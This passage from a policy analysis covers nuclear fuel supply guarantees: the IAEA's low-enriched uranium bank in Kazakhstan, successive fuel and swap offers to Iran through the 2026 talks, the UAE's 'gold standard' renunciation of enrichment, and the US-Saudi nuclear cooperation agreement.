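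Ukraine met some of the bank's conditions. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and a war with its traditional supplier must count as an exceptional circumstance. But it could still buy enriched uranium from Western companies, so it did not meet the condition that no other source be available. It instead needed someone to make the fuel assemblies. The American company Westinghouse had been supplying fuel for Ukraine's larger Soviet-designed reactors for years, and in 2023 it delivered the first assemblies for the smaller ones. Work on an alternative design had begun well before the invasion, and those years of work helped Ukraine more than a stock of uranium hexafluoride could have.

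Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia also had Soviet-designed reactors that relied wholly or largely on Russian fuel. The European Union left nuclear fuel out of its early sanctions, and Russia went on delivering. These countries used the time to build up stocks and sign contracts with Westinghouse or the French manufacturer Framatome. Uranium from the bank would not have shortened the wait for the new fuel assemblies, because they had to be designed, tested and licensed.

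The American ban of 2024 caused a different problem because American utilities had been getting about a quarter of their enrichment from Russia, or around 4 million SWU a year. In November 2024, Russia responded with its own restrictions on exports to the United States. The United States was ineligible to draw on the bank because, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Even if it had been eligible, the bank's whole stock would have replaced about two months of Russian supply. The United States government instead issued waivers and subsidised new plants.

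No power reactor is publicly known to have shut down since 2022 because it could not get enriched uranium. Customers had long-term contracts and stockpiles, and other suppliers began to expand, though the market price of enrichment roughly tripled between early 2022 and the end of 2024. The lack of known shutdowns supports the sceptics' view that the market can cope even with a large political shock, at least for countries able to pay.

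However, the bank was built for cases where suppliers refuse to sell, whereas in the crisis after 2022 it was mostly buyers who wanted to leave their supplier. These buyers chose when to leave, and Western governments helped them find replacements. A small country that had quarrelled with the major suppliers would get no such help, so the years since 2022 show little about how it would fare.

The war exposed a weakness in the bank, because the agency's tested route to the sea runs through Russia. If Ukraine had qualified for a delivery, Russia would have had to carry uranium across its territory for a country it was fighting. The transit agreement requires Russia to let the uranium through, but the IAEA cannot enforce this if Russia closes its border. The agreement with China reduces this risk, although the agency has not yet sent uranium that way. A customer that had banned Russian enriched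 uranium might also refuse the 28 cylinders that Russia enriched, which would leave a little over half the stock available to it.

### Size, fabrication and eligibility

The bank is too small for a large programme such as India's, but its supporters never meant it for one. An American official told Horner that it was for countries "just starting out". For a country with a single reactor, three reloads would give it several years to find another supplier or settle the dispute. That should be enough if only one such country loses its supply at a time. But Turkey, Bangladesh, Egypt and Belarus have all bought their first nuclear power stations from Russia. If Russia stopped supplying all four, the bank could not supply them for long, and the published criteria include no rule for dividing the stock among them.

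The bank's lack of finished fuel is harder to excuse given what happened after 2022. Its defenders can reply that hexafluoride can be made into fuel for almost any light-water reactor, while an assembly fits only one design. As a modest improvement, Rauf suggested holding uranium at three enrichment levels so that the bank could supply at least one reload for every reactor design on the market. Kazakhstan can also now make some fuel domestically, using Framatome's technology, and Chinese customers buy it. Hexafluoride is probably enough for Western designs with several competing manufacturers. But the bank gives very little protection to a country whose reactor takes assemblies from only one maker if that maker has cut it off.

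Eligibility presents a more basic difficulty, as it did for the earlier schemes. The countries most likely to lose their suppliers are those under suspicion, such as Iran, and the bank excludes them. Loosening the rules would be dangerous, though. If the entire stock is at 4.95%, a state with a hidden enrichment plant could turn it into

90,000 kg × (0.0495 − 0.00711) / (0.90 − 0.00711) ≈ 4,270 kg

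of 90% uranium, enough for about 170 bombs at 25 kg each. A single delivery of 22.6 tonnes would be enough for about 43. The agency would be foolish to hand this over while its inspectors had unanswered questions about the recipient.

The safeguards conditions are reasonable, even though they exclude some of the states that most want a guarantee. The requirement to have tried every other source is more questionable. It protects the market from subsidised competition, but the bank charges the full cost of restocking, so it could hardly undercut other suppliers. A country might also have to collect refusals for months before applying, while its reactor used up the last of its fuel. The agency could shorten this wait without relaxing the safeguards conditions by approving eligible countries in advance and agreeing with manufacturers on how to make the fuel.

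## Fuel offers to Iran

Iran cannot draw on the bank in Kazakhstan, but governments have offered it fuel in other ways since the 1970s, including shares in enrichment plants, delivery contracts, swaps and, in February 2026, free fuel. Iran is the hardest test of whether foreign fuel can replace a country's own enrichment, because it has lost suppliers for political reasons and had a secret weapons programme until 2003.

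### A share in Eurodif

In the mid-1970s the Shah planned about twenty power reactors and wanted a secure source of fuel for them. Iran lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the Eurodif enrichment plant and, through a joint company, acquired an indirect 10% share that entitled it to a tenth of the output. Iran gave up little in return and did not promise to forgo enrichment.

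The revolutionary government of 1979 cancelled most of the reactors, stopped paying its share of Eurodif's costs and asked for the loan back. A French court froze the loan while Eurodif claimed compensation. Iran later revived its nuclear plans and demanded uranium as well as money. Under a settlement at the end of 1991, France repaid about $1.6 billion in all, including interest. Iran remained a shareholder in Eurodif but was never able to obtain any uranium from it.

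Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign suppliers cannot be trusted. The history only partly supports them. Iran's stake in Eurodif did not give it a secure supply, but Iran broke the contract first, and it had no working power reactor that needed the fuel.

### Russian fuel for Bushehr

The German company Kraftwerk Union began building a power station at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, in 1975 and left it unfinished after the revolution. Russia agreed in 1995 to complete it. American officials worried about the plutonium that would build up in the spent fuel, so Russia agreed to supply fuel only if Iran returned it once it had cooled. Russia and Iran signed the fuel agreement in February 2005. Iran pays for the fuel and did not have to give up enrichment to get it.

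Russia held back the first delivery of fuel for the Bushehr reactor in 2007, citing unpaid bills. Many Iranians suspected that Moscow was applying pressure over the enrichment plant at Natanz. When the fuel began to arrive that December, President Bush argued that Iran had no need to learn how to enrich uranium. Iran replied that it would need fuel for other reactors and continued enriching. The Bushehr reactor joined the grid in September 2011.

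Russia's agreement to supply fuel for the Bushehr reactor and take back the spent fuel has lasted longer than any other fuel offer to Iran. It protected Russia's sale of the reactor and, at least on paper, gave the United States the removal of the plutonium in the spent fuel from Iran. The Security Council exempted Bushehr when it imposed sanctions on the rest of Iran's nuclear programme. The arrangement did not require any party to settle the dispute over enrichment.

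### Offers to enrich abroad, 2005 and 2006

The next offers did require Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran had suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and in August 2005 the three governments proposed a lasting halt. They offered assured fuel supplies, backed by a reserve in a third country, if Iran made a binding commitment to forgo all fuel cycle work except building reactors. Iran rejected the proposal within days and restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan.

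In September President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the UN General Assembly that foreign companies could become partners in enrichment inside Iran. Russia responded by proposing a joint venture on its own territory. Iran would convert its uranium into hexafluoride and ship it to Russia, where the joint venture would enrich it. Iran would be a part owner but would have no access to the centrifuges, much as with Eurodif.

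In February 2006 Iran said it agreed in principle to the Russian plan, but insisted on keeping a small enrichment programme at home for research. Western governments refused, and in March the Iranian foreign ministry said the plan was no longer on its agenda. In June the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany offered Iran a share in a Russian plant again, along with a five-year reserve of fuel. Iran refused to suspend enrichment, which was a condition for starting talks.

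In April 2006 Iran was running 164 centrifuges of an early type that delivers roughly 1 SWU a year each. A reactor the size of Bushehr needs about 140,000 SWU a year, so the machines that Iran refused to switch off could have supplied about 0.1% of the reactor's fuel. Iran was protecting its ability to learn enrichment, which Western governments were trying to prevent.

### The fuel swap of 2009 and 2010

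In 2009 the Tehran Research Reactor was running low on its Argentine fuel, and Iran asked the IAEA for help in buying more. In Vienna that October, the United States, Russia, France and the agency proposed a swap. Iran could continue enriching uranium but would send 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium abroad in one shipment before the end of the year. Russia would enrich it to just under 20%, and France would make it into about 120 kg of fuel for the reactor.

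The amount was large enough to matter. The 1,200 kg almost certainly refers to hexafluoride, which contains about 810 kg of uranium. If this was enriched to 3.5%, it could yield

810 × (0.035 − 0.00711) / (0.90 − 0.00711) ≈ 25 kg

of 90% uranium, or one bomb's worth. Iran had about 1,500 kg of this hexafluoride in the summer of 2009. The swap would have left it with 300 kg, enough for only about a quarter of a bomb.

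Iranian negotiators accepted the idea in principle, but Iranian politicians of almost every faction attacked it. France needed about a year to make the fuel, so Iran would have had to give up most of its enriched uranium long before it received any fuel. Iran asked instead for a simultaneous exchange on its own soil, in smaller batches. That would have protected Iran from being cheated, but it would also have kept the uranium in the country for longer, and the other side wanted it removed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% itself.

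Brazil and Turkey then negotiated a way round the problem of who would go first. Under the Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010, Iran would deposit the same 1,200 kg of uranium in Turkey within a month and remain its owner. Iran would receive 120 kg of reactor fuel within a year. If the suppliers did not keep to the terms, Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request. The release rule was like the loosest scheme for the plutonium store, except that Iran could reclaim its uranium only if the suppliers broke the terms.

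By then Iran had about 2,400 kg of hexafluoride, so removing 1,200 kg would have left it with another bomb's worth. The declaration also did not mention Iran's new enrichment to 20%. The United States circulated a draft sanctions resolution the next day, and the Security Council adopted it in June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. The American objections were sound, but in April President Obama had written to Brazil's president that depositing 1,200 kg in Turkey was a possible compromise. Brazil and Turkey felt misled, and Iran could claim that it had been sanctioned after accepting an American idea. In 2012 Iran loaded the reactor with fuel elements it had made itself.

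### The 2015 deal

The nuclear deal of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iranian enrichment rather than trying to replace it. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. For ten years it could run only 5,060 early-model centrifuges. In exchange, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions and accepted wide-ranging inspections as sufficient assurance about the remaining plants.

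The deal included fuel arrangements only as supplements. Iran could import fuel for the Tehran reactor, and Russia continued to supply Bushehr. Iran also sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium, according to a Romanian news report, Antena 3's *Kazahstanul se oferă să depoziteze uraniul îmbogățit al Iranului*. This swap was much larger than the one that failed in 2009. It probably succeeded because Iran kept its enrichment plant and got sanctions relief as well as uranium.

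The 5,060 centrifuges could deliver at most about 5,000 SWU a year, less than 4% of what Bushehr needs, so the arrangement made little sense as a fuel programme. The other governments recognised that Iran could enrich in return for a programme small enough to monitor.

The deal worked until May 2018, when the United States left it even though inspectors had confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. American critics had objected that most of the limits would expire, which according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) would happen between eight and 25 years after signing.

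### The consortium of 2025

Iran and the United States began new talks in April 2025. Abbas Araghchi, the Iranian foreign minister, called enrichment "non-negotiable" and wanted recognition of Iran's right to make fuel for its power plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, U.S. Begin Nuclear Talks*. Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, sent a written proposal at the end of May. Neither government published it, but press reports described a regional consortium, possibly including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, that would enrich uranium for all its members under international inspection. Iran could reportedly enrich at a low level until the consortium's plant was ready and would then stop.

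Iran was willing to admit foreign partners to a plant on its own soil, as Ahmadinejad had suggested twenty years earlier, but the United States wanted the plant elsewhere. A consortium in Iran would have given the partners' staff a reason to be on site every day, but Iran could have expelled them and kept the machines. A plant in another Gulf state would have left Iran in the position it had disliked at Eurodif.

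In early June Trump wrote that the United States would not allow any enrichment, which contradicted the reported terms of his envoy's proposal. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the proposal two days later. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States later bombed the enrichment sites.

### Free fuel in February 2026

The talks resumed in February 2026 with Oman as mediator. After the second round, Araghchi claimed that the United States had not asked for zero enrichment and that Iran had not offered to suspend enrichment, as Heavey (2026) reported in *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says*. But sources of the Wall Street Journal said that Iran had proposed a temporary suspension and the transfer of part of its stock to a third country, according to Digi24's *Iranul a respins condițiile empirice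 impuse de SUA pentru a evita războiul*. At the last round in Geneva on 26 February, Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner reportedly demanded that Iran destroy its three main nuclear sites and hand all its enriched uranium to the United States.

Iran brought its own proposal. Davenport, who has heard officials describe it, writes that Iran would have paused enrichment for several years and then resumed it to fuel research reactors it planned to build. It would have enriched uranium to as much as 20% in up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced type, without accumulating enriched gas. Araghchi later confirmed that Iran had also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60%.

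This was a large programme for a few research reactors. A cascade holds roughly 170 machines, and outside estimates of an IR-6's output are 5 SWU a year or more, so 30 cascades would produce at least 25,000 SWU a year. The Tehran reactor uses up to 7 kg of 20% uranium a year, which takes less than 300 SWU to make. The 30 cascades could also produce about five bombs' worth of 90% uranium a year from natural uranium. Davenport also considers the proposal too loose, but she treats it as an opening bid.

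Witkoff responded by offering Iran free fuel if it gave up enrichment. By his account, the Iranians called the offer "an assault on our dignity". He repeated the story on television with "their" in place of "our", according to Fox News' *Trump’s special envoy to the Middle East explains how Iran negotiations* (2026).

American officials described the terms inconsistently. Iran International's *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026) gives the White House version, and TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt* gives the version with a ten-year halt to enrichment.

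| Who described the offer | What Iran would give up | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Witkoff, in a briefing on 3 March | Its own enrichment | Free fuel for research reactors |
| Witkoff, on Fox News | Enrichment for ten years | Fuel paid for by the United States |
| Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, on 4 March | All enrichment plants, permanently | Fuel, an end to sanctions and a joint civilian programme with American investment |

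A ten-year pause and permanent dismantling are very different demands. Axios reported that Witkoff had also told donors to a pro-Israel lobby group that any deal must have no end date, which is inconsistent with a ten-year pause. The negotiators may have offered several options. But if the officials who made the offer described it in three ways within days, the Iranians may not have known exactly what they were refusing.

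Oman's foreign minister saw "significant progress" and announced technical talks in Vienna for the following week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after the Geneva meeting.

### Why Iran refused

American officials concluded that Iran wanted a bomb. In L'Orient Today's *US accuses Iran of 'games and tricks' in nuclear talks* (2026), an unnamed senior official says that Iran meant to preserve its ability to enrich uranium so that it could eventually make a weapon. Witkoff reasoned that a government interested only in medical isotopes would have accepted free fuel.

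Davenport answers that Iran's refusal should not have surprised Witkoff. Iran had rejected zero enrichment for two decades and regarded enrichment as a matter of sovereignty. It also had little reason to trust the United States, which had abandoned the 2015 deal while Iran was complying and had joined Israel's attack in June 2025 during negotiations. American fuel would have required a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and Davenport found no sign that Witkoff had raised this. She adds that he mistook the Tehran reactor's fuel for a hidden stockpile, although inspectors had been counting it for years.

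Witkoff gave a fuller account in an interview with CNBC (2026) on 10 March, but did not mention the fuel offer. He said the Iranians had opened by claiming an "inalienable right" to enrich, then pointed out that their 60% uranium was enough for 11 bombs. He said they had also refused to give up through diplomacy what the United States had failed to destroy by force. He argued that nobody enriches to 60% without wanting a weapon. His errors about the research reactor do not affect this argument.

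The figure of 11 bombs is about right. The table uses the IAEA's estimate of the stock on 13 June 2025, as Davenport reports it, and applies the mass balance and the separative work formula. For further enrichment to 90%, the calculation sets tails at the natural concentration. The yields are upper limits because the agency's categories cover uranium enriched "up to" each level.

| Enrichment | Uranium | Possible 90% uranium | Bombs at 25 kg | Share of the work already done |
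|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 293 kg | 11 to 12 | 98% |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 40 kg | 1 to 2 | 92% |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 289 kg | 11 to 12 | 78% |

Iran's 60% enriched uranium is much stronger evidence of interest in a weapon than its refusal of free fuel, because a government that needed only reactor fuel would not have made it. But it does not prove that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Iran started making it three years after the United States left the nuclear deal, partly to gain leverage, and then offered to dilute it. Davenport cites American intelligence assessments that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, and Rafael Grossi of the IAEA saw no "structured" weapons programme in March 2026. The stockpile is consistent with a government that wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly, whether or not it intended to build one.

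Fear of losing supply explains only part of Iran's record. It explains the failure of the 2009 swap well, since Iran would have had to hand over its uranium a year before receiving the fuel. It does not explain why Iran insisted on keeping 164 centrifuges in 2006, or why it insisted in 2015 on an enrichment programme that could not fuel its one power station. Iran refused the offers of 2005, 2006, 2025 and 2026, which required it to end enrichment, but accepted Argentine fuel, Russian fuel and the limits of 2015, which did not. Sovereignty and a wish to keep a weapons option open would each explain this pattern well, so the refusals cannot show which mattered more.

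The sponsor's credibility would matter even to a government with neither motive. A president can promise free fuel for ten years but cannot bind his successor or Congress. This problem is hard to solve for power reactors, because one large reactor needs about 226 tonnes of fuel over ten years. It is easier to solve for the Tehran reactor, because ten years of its fuel contains at most 70 kg of 20% uranium, less than the roughly 116 kg needed for a bomb. The United States could have arranged for another country to deliver all of it in advance, as finished fuel elements, and Iran would not have had to trust anyone about later deliveries. Iran might still have refused, but the negotiators would then have learned much more about its motives.

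### Kazakhstan's offer to hold the 60% uranium

After the war began, the talks turned from supplying fuel to removing uranium. In April Trump claimed that Iran had agreed to let American and Iranian teams recover its enriched uranium and take it to the United States, but Iran's foreign ministry disputed this. In May he was reportedly willing to accept a 20-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban. Weiss (2026) lists these shifts in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*.

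At the end of May Grossi told the Financial Times that Kazakhstan was open to taking the 60% uranium if the two sides reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). He pointed out that the agency already had a secure site there, the fuel bank at the Ulba plant. On 1 June the Kazakh foreign ministry offered technical assistance if all the parties concluded the necessary agreements. The fuel bank's existing agreements cover only uranium enriched to less than 5%, so the new ones would have to go well beyond them. The plant has held highly enriched uranium before; in 1994 the United States removed about 600 kg left over from the Soviet period.

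Kazakhstan has some advantages as a custodian because it gets on with both Iran and the United States, and Trump had said that he would not be comfortable with Russia or China taking the uranium. The difficulty is the terms of release. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* cites Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group as saying that Iran would prefer a custodian that would give the uranium back. This would protect Iran if the United States abandoned another agreement, but it would also let Iran recover enough material for 11 bombs just when relations had broken down.

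The two governments came closest to settling the question in a memorandum signed in mid-June, which left the uranium in Iran. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and waived sanctions without ending them. American officials read the wording to reporters. AFP's *US Says Iran Agrees To Dilute Uranium Under Peace Deal* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to discuss a mechanism for the stockpile, with "down blending on site" under IAEA supervision as the minimum method. They were then to hold sixty days of talks on a final accord.

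Diluting the uranium would gain time but not permanently remove the material. Mixing 440.9 kg at 60% with about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium would give about 8.8 tonnes at 3.67%. Iran could still enrich this into about 293 kg of weapons-grade uranium, because the natural uranium adds as much uranium-235 as the second enrichment would leave in its tails. But reaching 90% would take about thirteen times as much enrichment work as it would without dilution. Dilution would therefore be most useful if Iran had few working centrifuges and inspectors could watch them.

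The memorandum did not last. Iran refused any new nuclear commitments in the first talks after the signing, according to *Iran rejects nuclear concessions in first US talks in Switzerland* (Al Bawaba, 2026). By late August, the Trump administration had reportedly ruled out a return to the June agreement (Benari, 2026, *Trump administration rejects return to June Iran deal*). At the United Nations in September, Iran offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Gulf, and resume nuclear talks within a week if the United States lifted its naval blockade and oil sanctions. Trump rejected the offer, according to *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal* (Ravid, 2026).

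In November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, reported a proposal from Qatar and Pakistan that would let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%, the level in the 2015 deal. Iran would lower the enrichment of its 60% uranium, perhaps with a third country's help, and inspectors would return. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) repeats the report, including the release of $6 billion to $9 billion in frozen Iranian money. Neither government is known to have confirmed these terms. If the report is accurate, the United States was considering a version of the deal it left in 2018.

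Iran publicly ruled out sending any uranium abroad. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said that the country "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" and denied that talks were taking place. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) adds that he had informed Russia, another possible destination, of this position. His statement rules out the Kazakh offer but not dilution inside Iran.

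Any agreement would have to begin with locating the uranium. Inspectors cannot verify where the 440.9 kg enriched to 60% is, or another 8,599.6 kg at lower enrichment, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi said in June that most people thought the 60% uranium was still near Isfahan. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant that Iran has declared there and inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September the Board of Governors referred Iran to the Security Council, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

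In late November Araghchi told the newspaper *Iran* that the mediators had suggested several ways of dealing with the 60% uranium and that some deserved study. On 29 November he said there was nothing new in the negotiations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*, Iran was still offering to reopen the strait within 48 hours of the United States lifting the blockade and its sanctions. The reported terms included nothing about uranium.

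## The United Arab Emirates and other states that gave up enrichment

The United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium at a time when Iran was refusing to stop. It now has four large power reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast west of Abu Dhabi, and imports all their fuel. This is the clearest case of a state buying fuel instead of making it, although the Emirates had no enrichment plant to give up.

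### The 2008 policy and the 2009 agreement

The Emirati government published its nuclear policy in April 2008. Officials expected the country to need 40 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2020, up from 16. They argued that there was too little natural gas, that burning oil would cost export revenue, that coal was dirty and would have to be imported, and that sun and wind could meet only 6 to 7% of peak demand. The policy also renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing in favour of long-term supply from abroad. A federal law of October 2009 prohibited both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (2010).

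A government can repeal its own law, but the Emirates also made the promise to the United States in a 123 agreement, which American law requires before major nuclear exports. Article 7, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), forbids the Emirates to have enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory or to do any related work there. President Obama told Congress that no partner had accepted such an obligation in an American agreement before. If the Emirates breaks it, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied, paying market value for it. The agreement runs for 30 years, but the ban continues after that for as long as American material or equipment remains in the country.

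In return, the United States made a much weaker promise, to "endeavor" to take "necessary and feasible" steps to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. India had received a firmer promise for Tarapur, and Congress overrode it, so the Emirates would have been unwise to rely on this clause alone.

The ban covers only Emirati territory, so the Emirates could presumably buy a share in an enrichment plant abroad, as Iran did with Eurodif. Article 12 preserves both countries' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The Emirates could therefore give up enrichment without conceding that other states had no right to it.

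The United States also confirmed that its terms for the Emirates would be "no less favorable" than those in its cooperation agreement with any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. Egypt had obtained a similar clause in 1981. If another state in the region gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for the details and for talks on amending their own agreement. They do not automatically gain the right to enrich, because any amendment needs American consent.

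### How Barakah gets its fuel

In August 2012 the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) signed six fuel supply contracts, worth about $3 billion, to cover the plant's first 15 years. ENEC's *Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation Awards Nuclear Fuel Supply Contracts* (2012) lists the suppliers.

| Stage | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Uranium One (Canada), Rio Tinto (Britain), Tenex (Russia), Areva (France) |
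| Conversion | ConverDyn (United States), Tenex, Areva |
| Enrichment | Urenco (Britain, Germany and the Netherlands), Tenex, Areva |
| Fabrication | KEPCO Nuclear Fuel (South Korea) |

The list is less diverse than it looks. Russia's Rosatom, which owns Tenex, already controlled Uranium One. World Nuclear News' *Bilateral secures UAE fuel supply* reports that Tenex was to provide about half of the enriched uranium. Under the plan, only one company was to make the finished fuel assemblies, the stage of fuel supply that caused the most trouble for owners of Soviet-designed reactors after 2022.

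Still, if the Emirates had quarreled with one government, it would have had other suppliers for every stage except fabrication. Barakah's four 1,400-megawatt reactors need about 784,000 SWU a year, at 140,000 SWU for each 1,000 megawatts. To replace Tenex, the Emirates would have to find roughly 390,000 SWU a year elsewhere, or about 0.6% of world capacity. That would be manageable in most years, though more expensive in a tight market.

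The contracts were to supply enough fuel to generate up to 450 million megawatt-hours. If all four reactors had started on schedule between 2017 and 2020 and run at 90% of capacity, they would have generated nearly 600 million megawatt-hours over the 15 years. The contracts therefore covered about three quarters of the plant's possible needs, and ENEC planned to buy more when prices were favourable. The fuel works out at less than one US cent per kilowatt-hour, so the Emirates could afford to pay somewhat more for a choice of suppliers.

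The first reactor began delivering electricity in 2020 and the fourth entered commercial operation in 2024. Reactors of this type should last about 60 years, so ENEC will have to renew its supply arrangements several times.

ENEC did not mention a fuel reserve when it announced the contracts. The American agreement allows the Emirates to store as much fuel as its reactors need to run continuously. When the two governments set the amount, they must take into account that the Emirates cannot make its own fuel.

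The IAEA's bank played little part in this. The Emirates pledged money towards it in August 2008, but had already renounced enrichment by then, and the bank held no uranium until 2019. Barakah would use all 90 tonnes in the bank in about eight and a half months. The Emirates relies on a competitive market with several suppliers, as the INFCE experts recommended in 1980, and has the bank only as a last resort.

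### What else the Emirates gained

Many countries that have never signed a ban on enrichment import reactor fuel. The Emirates could have done the same, so fuel was not the main thing they got in return for giving up enrichment.

The agreement gave the Emirates access to American nuclear technology. The Emirates chose South Korea's KEPCO to build Barakah, with an expected $10 billion in financing from South Korea's export bank. The Korean design used American technology, so it still needed American export approval.

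The promise also made the programme easier to accept in Washington. Some members of Congress worried about Emirati companies' trade with Iran, and one bill would have delayed nuclear exports until the president certified that the Emirates had tightened its controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, giving up enrichment and reprocessing greatly reduced concern about proliferation among many observers, including some in Congress. The Emirates had a lot to protect in its relationship with the United States. It hosted American forces at Al Dhafra air base, and in 2007 and 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of more than $19.4 billion in possible arms sales to it.

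Emirati officials also wanted recognition. In its statement *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009), the UAE Embassy called the country's approach a "new global gold standard". "Gold standard" became the name for any 123 agreement in which the partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing.

A reliable fuel supply was therefore necessary for the Emirati decision to give up enrichment, but it probably does not explain the decision. The Emirates had no centrifuges or enrichment workforce, and no national pride tied to either. They lost little by giving up enrichment, and they gained reactors, American goodwill and a good reputation. Iran, by contrast, had an enrichment programme to lose and far worse relations with the suppliers.

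The Emirati commitment came under strain when the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, had told him the Emirates no longer felt bound by its agreement, according to CBS News' *After Iran nuke deal, another country shows new interest in uranium*. The equal-terms clause did not apply because it covers only American nuclear cooperation agreements, and the Iran deal was not one. In May 2016 Otaiba said publicly that "we are not planning to change our position", as the Arms Control Association's *UAE Still Committed to Nuclear Pact* reports. The legal bar may have helped by making the commitment harder to reverse, though the Emirates had no urgent need for an enrichment plant anyway.

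### Taiwan, Vietnam and Jordan

Obama had told Congress that the Emirati agreement could be a model for the Middle East, but the first government to follow it was Taiwan's, which accepted a legal ban on enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement that took effect in 2014. The United States had already made Taiwan abandon secret work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and Taiwan depended on American arms. Its acceptance therefore shows how much leverage the United States had, but offers little evidence about whether fuel guarantees persuade states not to enrich.

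Vietnam got softer terms the same year. Its agreement states a nonbinding intention to rely on the international fuel market. Vietnam had already arranged to buy its first reactors from Russia. It cancelled that project in 2016 and later revived it.

Jordan refused the ban because it had uranium deposits it hoped to exploit and did not want to sign away a right that other NPT members kept. Talks with the United States stalled, and in 2013 Jordan chose Russia to build its reactors. That plan collapsed in 2018 over financing.

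Neither Vietnam nor Jordan has built an enrichment plant. Both are at an early stage and have little money to spare, and the cost of enrichment may be enough to deter such countries without a treaty. The United States lost influence with Jordan by insisting on the ban, and it is hard to see what security it gained. Supporters of the ban could reply that a promise is easiest to get before a country has the money and expertise to build a plant.

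### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia plans two 1,400-megawatt reactors and has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the country wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including exports. Talks with the United States stalled for years because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment or accept the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol.

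In 2025 the Trump administration dropped both demands. The two governments announced in November that they had finished negotiating, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that President Trump was reviewing a draft in May 2026. The energy ministers signed on 20 and 22 July. Trump posted the next day that the agreement depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, notes that Saudi Arabia did not respond. The text sent to Congress on 24 August omits this condition.

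Reports that the agreement "allows" Saudi Arabia to enrich are slightly too simple. Trump claimed that it does not, according to NucNet, and that is further from the text. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the agreement, sets out the steps:

1. The two countries carry out a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion.
2. They can then agree in writing to enrich uranium covered by the agreement, at first to no more than 5%.
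3. After another study, they can agree to go up to 20%, by which point about nine tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium is done.

The United States would not share centrifuge designs. One reported option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia, keeping Saudi staff away from the machines. NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes an administration memo that says the United States has no obligation to transfer enrichment technology. But the Wall Street Journal reported that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another partner after ten years. Two confidential letters accompanying the agreement may cover this point.

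Saudi Arabia should find it hard to show that an enrichment plant would be commercially viable. Its two planned reactors would need about 390,000 SWU a year, 9% of the capacity of Urenco's American plant, and Saudi uranium looks expensive to mine. But a plant just large enough to supply those reactors could make about two tonnes of uranium enriched to 90% a year, enough for some 80 bombs. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did.

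The agreement provides for special inspections instead of the Additional Protocol. These cover sites where the two countries work together, which the IAEA can visit at 24 hours' notice. But the Arms Control Association points out that the arrangement does not appear to give inspectors access to undeclared sites elsewhere, where a secret plant would presumably be.

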